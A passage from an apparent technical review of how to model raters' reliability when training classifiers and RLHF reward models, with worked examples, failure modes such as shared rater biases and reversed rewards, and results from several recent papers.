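
Single labels have the lower limit when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and single labels also did better in experiments with much less accurate raters. For 100 raters and 95% confidence, the proof requires at least 4.8 million labels, far more than the experiments used.

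### Language models and raters of mixed quality

A recent counterpart for language models learns the raters' quality and the task at the same time. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, assume that a rater either gives the answer the model would give or guesses. With K possible labels,

P(rater gives label y) = β_r × P(model gives y) + (1 − β_r)/K

Training adjusts the model and every β_r together. If a rater's labels often seem random compared with the model's predictions, β_r falls and those labels have less effect.

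The method came first in all 12 settings with real labels for personal attacks, toxicity and film reviews, by an average of 2.9 percentage points over the best alternative. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built each training set from the raters who agreed most and least with the correct labels, using 150 of each for the attack data. An ordinary pool has more raters in the middle, so the gain would probably be smaller. In simulations with three raters, mostly with one label per question, the method beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 settings, by an average of 5.0 points.

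The estimates of β_r still depend on an assumption about the items. Suppose the only labels are yes and no, and a rater says yes to 80% of a group of similar comments. This is consistent with a perfect rater (β_r = 1) and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80%. It is equally consistent with a β_r of 0.6 and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 100%, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. If other raters say yes to 90% of such comments, we can infer that this rater is less reliable than they are. As with variances, it is easier to estimate differences between raters from single labels than to estimate each rater's absolute reliability.

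### When the model misjudges the raters

The most serious failure occurs when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose 80% of raters always choose the longer of two answers, even though it is worse in 30% of pairs. A model trained on the raters' choices will learn to prefer longer answers. Raters who choose correctly will disagree with the model on 30% of pairs and appear only 70% accurate, while the others appear perfect. Reweighting the labels by this apparent accuracy then reduces the influence of the raters who chose correctly.

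Shared mistakes can also be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and whether the trained model would reproduce that shift. If all the raters are tired on Friday, for example, the model will learn their tired judgements as correct for the kinds of item they rated that day.

Raters who handle unusual items can look worse than they are when they are judged by their agreement with a model. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of general questions but only 70% of medical ones. A doctor who labels only medical questions and is always right will agree with the model 70% of the time, while someone who labels general questions and is right 80% of the time will agree with it 74% of the time. Comparing raters only on the same kind of item would avoid this error. *Reinforcement Learning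 from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the related point that one reliability figure per rater is too simple, because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others.

Raters with minority views can also look careless. If 70% of raters find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive, the model will predict "harmless", and the 30%'s ratings will count for less on similar jokes. *NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this by estimating a separate set of correct labels for each group of raters. The analyst has to know which groups matter, and with one label per item, a model has to predict how each group would label the items that other groups rated.

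Finally, a flexible model can memorise the labels. *CleanRM* (2026) shows mathematically how ordinary training pushes a model to memorise wrong labels where they are common. If the model reproduces every label, each rater agrees with it 100% of the time and appears perfect, the same failure as with Dawid–Skene. The simplest protection is to divide the raters into groups and compare each group's labels with the predictions of a model trained only on the other groups' labels, so that a rater can't look accurate because the model memorised their mistakes.

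### Choosing between two answers

To train chatbots, developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking them to score each one. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

When a rater compares two answers, uniform strictness cancels out, just as it does when the same rater scores both systems. The choice can still reflect the rater's inconsistency, personal tastes and any habit of picking the answer on a particular side.

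The standard model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. With a separate slope α_r for each rater and a term b_r for favouring the first answer, it is

P(r prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_r(q_i − q_j) − b_r))

Here q is quality, or difficulty with the sign reversed, and i is the answer the rater sees first. If two answers differ by 1 unit of quality, raters with no position habit and slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5 would choose the better one 88%, 73% and 62% of the time. A rater with a slope of zero is guessing, and a rater with a negative slope usually chooses the worse answer.

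If the answers in each pair are shown in random order, one label per pair is enough to detect whether a rater tends to favour the first or second position. A rater who picks the first answer in 60% of many pairs favours that position, since the better answer comes first only half the time. Random order also prevents this habit from favouring one AI system, though the habit still makes the rater's choices noisier.

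### What slopes do to the reward

Ignoring raters' slopes distorts the estimated differences in quality between answers. Suppose half the raters have a slope of 2 and the other half guess. When one answer is better by 1 unit, 69% of choices favour it, and a reward model with a single slope of 1 estimates the gap as 0.80. When the answer is better by 3 units, 75% of choices favour it and the estimate is 1.09. The true gap is three times as large in the second case, but the estimate is only 1.4 times as large.

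If the better raters handle different items from the other raters, the distortion can change what the chatbot learns. Suppose raters with a slope of 2 compare medical answers and raters with a slope of 0.5 compare poems. Improving a medical answer by 1 unit would then raise the reward by 2, while an equal improvement in a poem would raise it by 0.5, so training would overemphasize medical answers.

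A model with rater slopes changes how much it learns from each choice. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show that the effect of a choice on the reward is proportional to

α_r × (actual choice − predicted probability)

At the start of training, the predicted probability is 0.5 for every pair, so a rater with a slope of 2 has four times the influence of one with a slope of 0.5. A rater who guesses has a slope of 0 and therefore no influence, and the model reverses the choices of a rater with a negative slope.

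### Why the slope needs shared features

Suppose every answer appears in only one pair, and every pair has one label. If the model can give each answer any reward, it can fit every choice by giving the chosen answer a much higher reward than the other. This works for any positive slope, so the choices contain no information about which raters are reliable.

The model has to calculate rewards from features that the answers share. For example, Ana and Ben might judge different pairs of answers, each with a factual error in one answer. If Ana picks the accurate answer 88% of the time and Ben 62%, their log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so Ana's slope is four times Ben's. This comparison assumes that the errors in their pairs are about equally serious and that both raters are trying to judge accuracy. If Ben knowingly prefers a friendly answer with a small mistake, he will look careless.

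The features determine only the ratios of the slopes, because doubling every slope and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by standardising the rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets the slope depend on the rater's characteristics, such as age, and fixes part of that relationship in advance. This approach can also estimate a slope for a rater with only a few labels, but it assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics are equally reliable.

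Flexible reward models are harder to analyse. Hosseini and colleagues prove that their model can recover rewards and slopes up to a common scale and sign if raters are linked by pairs they have judged in common. In their experiments, each rater judged different pairs, so only the shared neural network connected the raters. They state that their proof does not cover this case.

The method can reverse the sign of the reward, which would train a system to do the opposite of what people want. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs when every reward started at zero, but in only 36% of runs when the rewards started with large random differences. With three bad raters and one good one, starting from zero produced the reversed reward every time.

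Choices between two answers alone also can't identify the distribution of preferences among raters, according to a proof reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Identifying it requires people to rank three or more answers.

### Did modelling the raters help?

Shejole and colleagues tested rater slopes on two sets of real comparisons with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

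| Model | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry without rater terms | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| With rater slopes | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| With each rater's chance of reversing the choice | 79.17% | 70.02% |

The gain for faces was tiny, probably because the organisers had already removed people who failed easy comparisons. When the researchers added simulated bad raters, up to 44% of the total, the models with slopes degraded much less than the ordinary one. Modelling raters may therefore be most useful when there was no quality control, and add little when it was good.

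These data are also more favourable than most chatbot data. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons and each passage in about 50, so raters were linked through the items even if no two raters judged the same pair. A chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, in which case raters can be linked only through the answer's features.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used the PRISM data, in which people scored AI responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then estimated a slope and an offset for each person to convert the model's output into that person's scores. With partial pooling, the typical error in predicting a person's scores fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting for strictness, which cancels out when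 comparing scores from the same person.

The share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because this kind of adjustment doesn't change the order of one person's scores. The correction made predictions worse for 28% of people. Raj warns that partial pooling can erase real differences when people from minority groups have given few ratings.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel the training pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from other people rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. These gains are hard to credit to the rater correction, because the uncorrected reward model would nearly always pick the same winners. Replacing human choices with a model's choices may have produced most of the improvement.

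More direct evidence comes from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, who trained language models on preference pairs while estimating each rater's accuracy. Their method calculates the chance that each label is correct from both the rater's accuracy and the model's own prediction. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time, but the model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 10%. The chance that the label is correct is then

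0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The next round of training favors the choice opposite to the human label. This helps if the model is right, but a confident model can also override a correct label.

Cao and colleagues tested the method with four training algorithms and two base models, and it generally helped. It raised win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Cao and colleagues also prove that repeated updates recover each rater's true accuracy, but only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences.

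Some newer methods would not help with single labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability with a version of Dawid–Skene and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Its measure of agreement is 0.03 out of 1 when five equally reliable raters split three to two, but a pair with only one vote always gets 1, however careless the rater.

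Hosseini and colleagues found the largest gains, in simulated robot control. In one task, four simulated raters judged different pairs, and one of them always favoured the worse attempt. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with rater slopes, roughly twice as often as with the best competing method. The advantage was smaller when that rater guessed instead. This smaller advantage is a better guide to ordinary projects, because real raters rarely reverse nearly every choice.

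A team can check whether rater modelling helps by training two models on the same labels, one with rater terms and one without, and comparing their accuracy on items with agreed scores. Held-out single labels are a poor test because, as with automated judges, a model that reproduces the raters' mistakes can score higher than an accurate one. Detecting a small gain takes many items with agreed scores. If the two models give different answers on 10% of 500 items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A test of that size would probably detect a gain of 5 points but not the 0.2-point gain from adding rater slopes for the faces.
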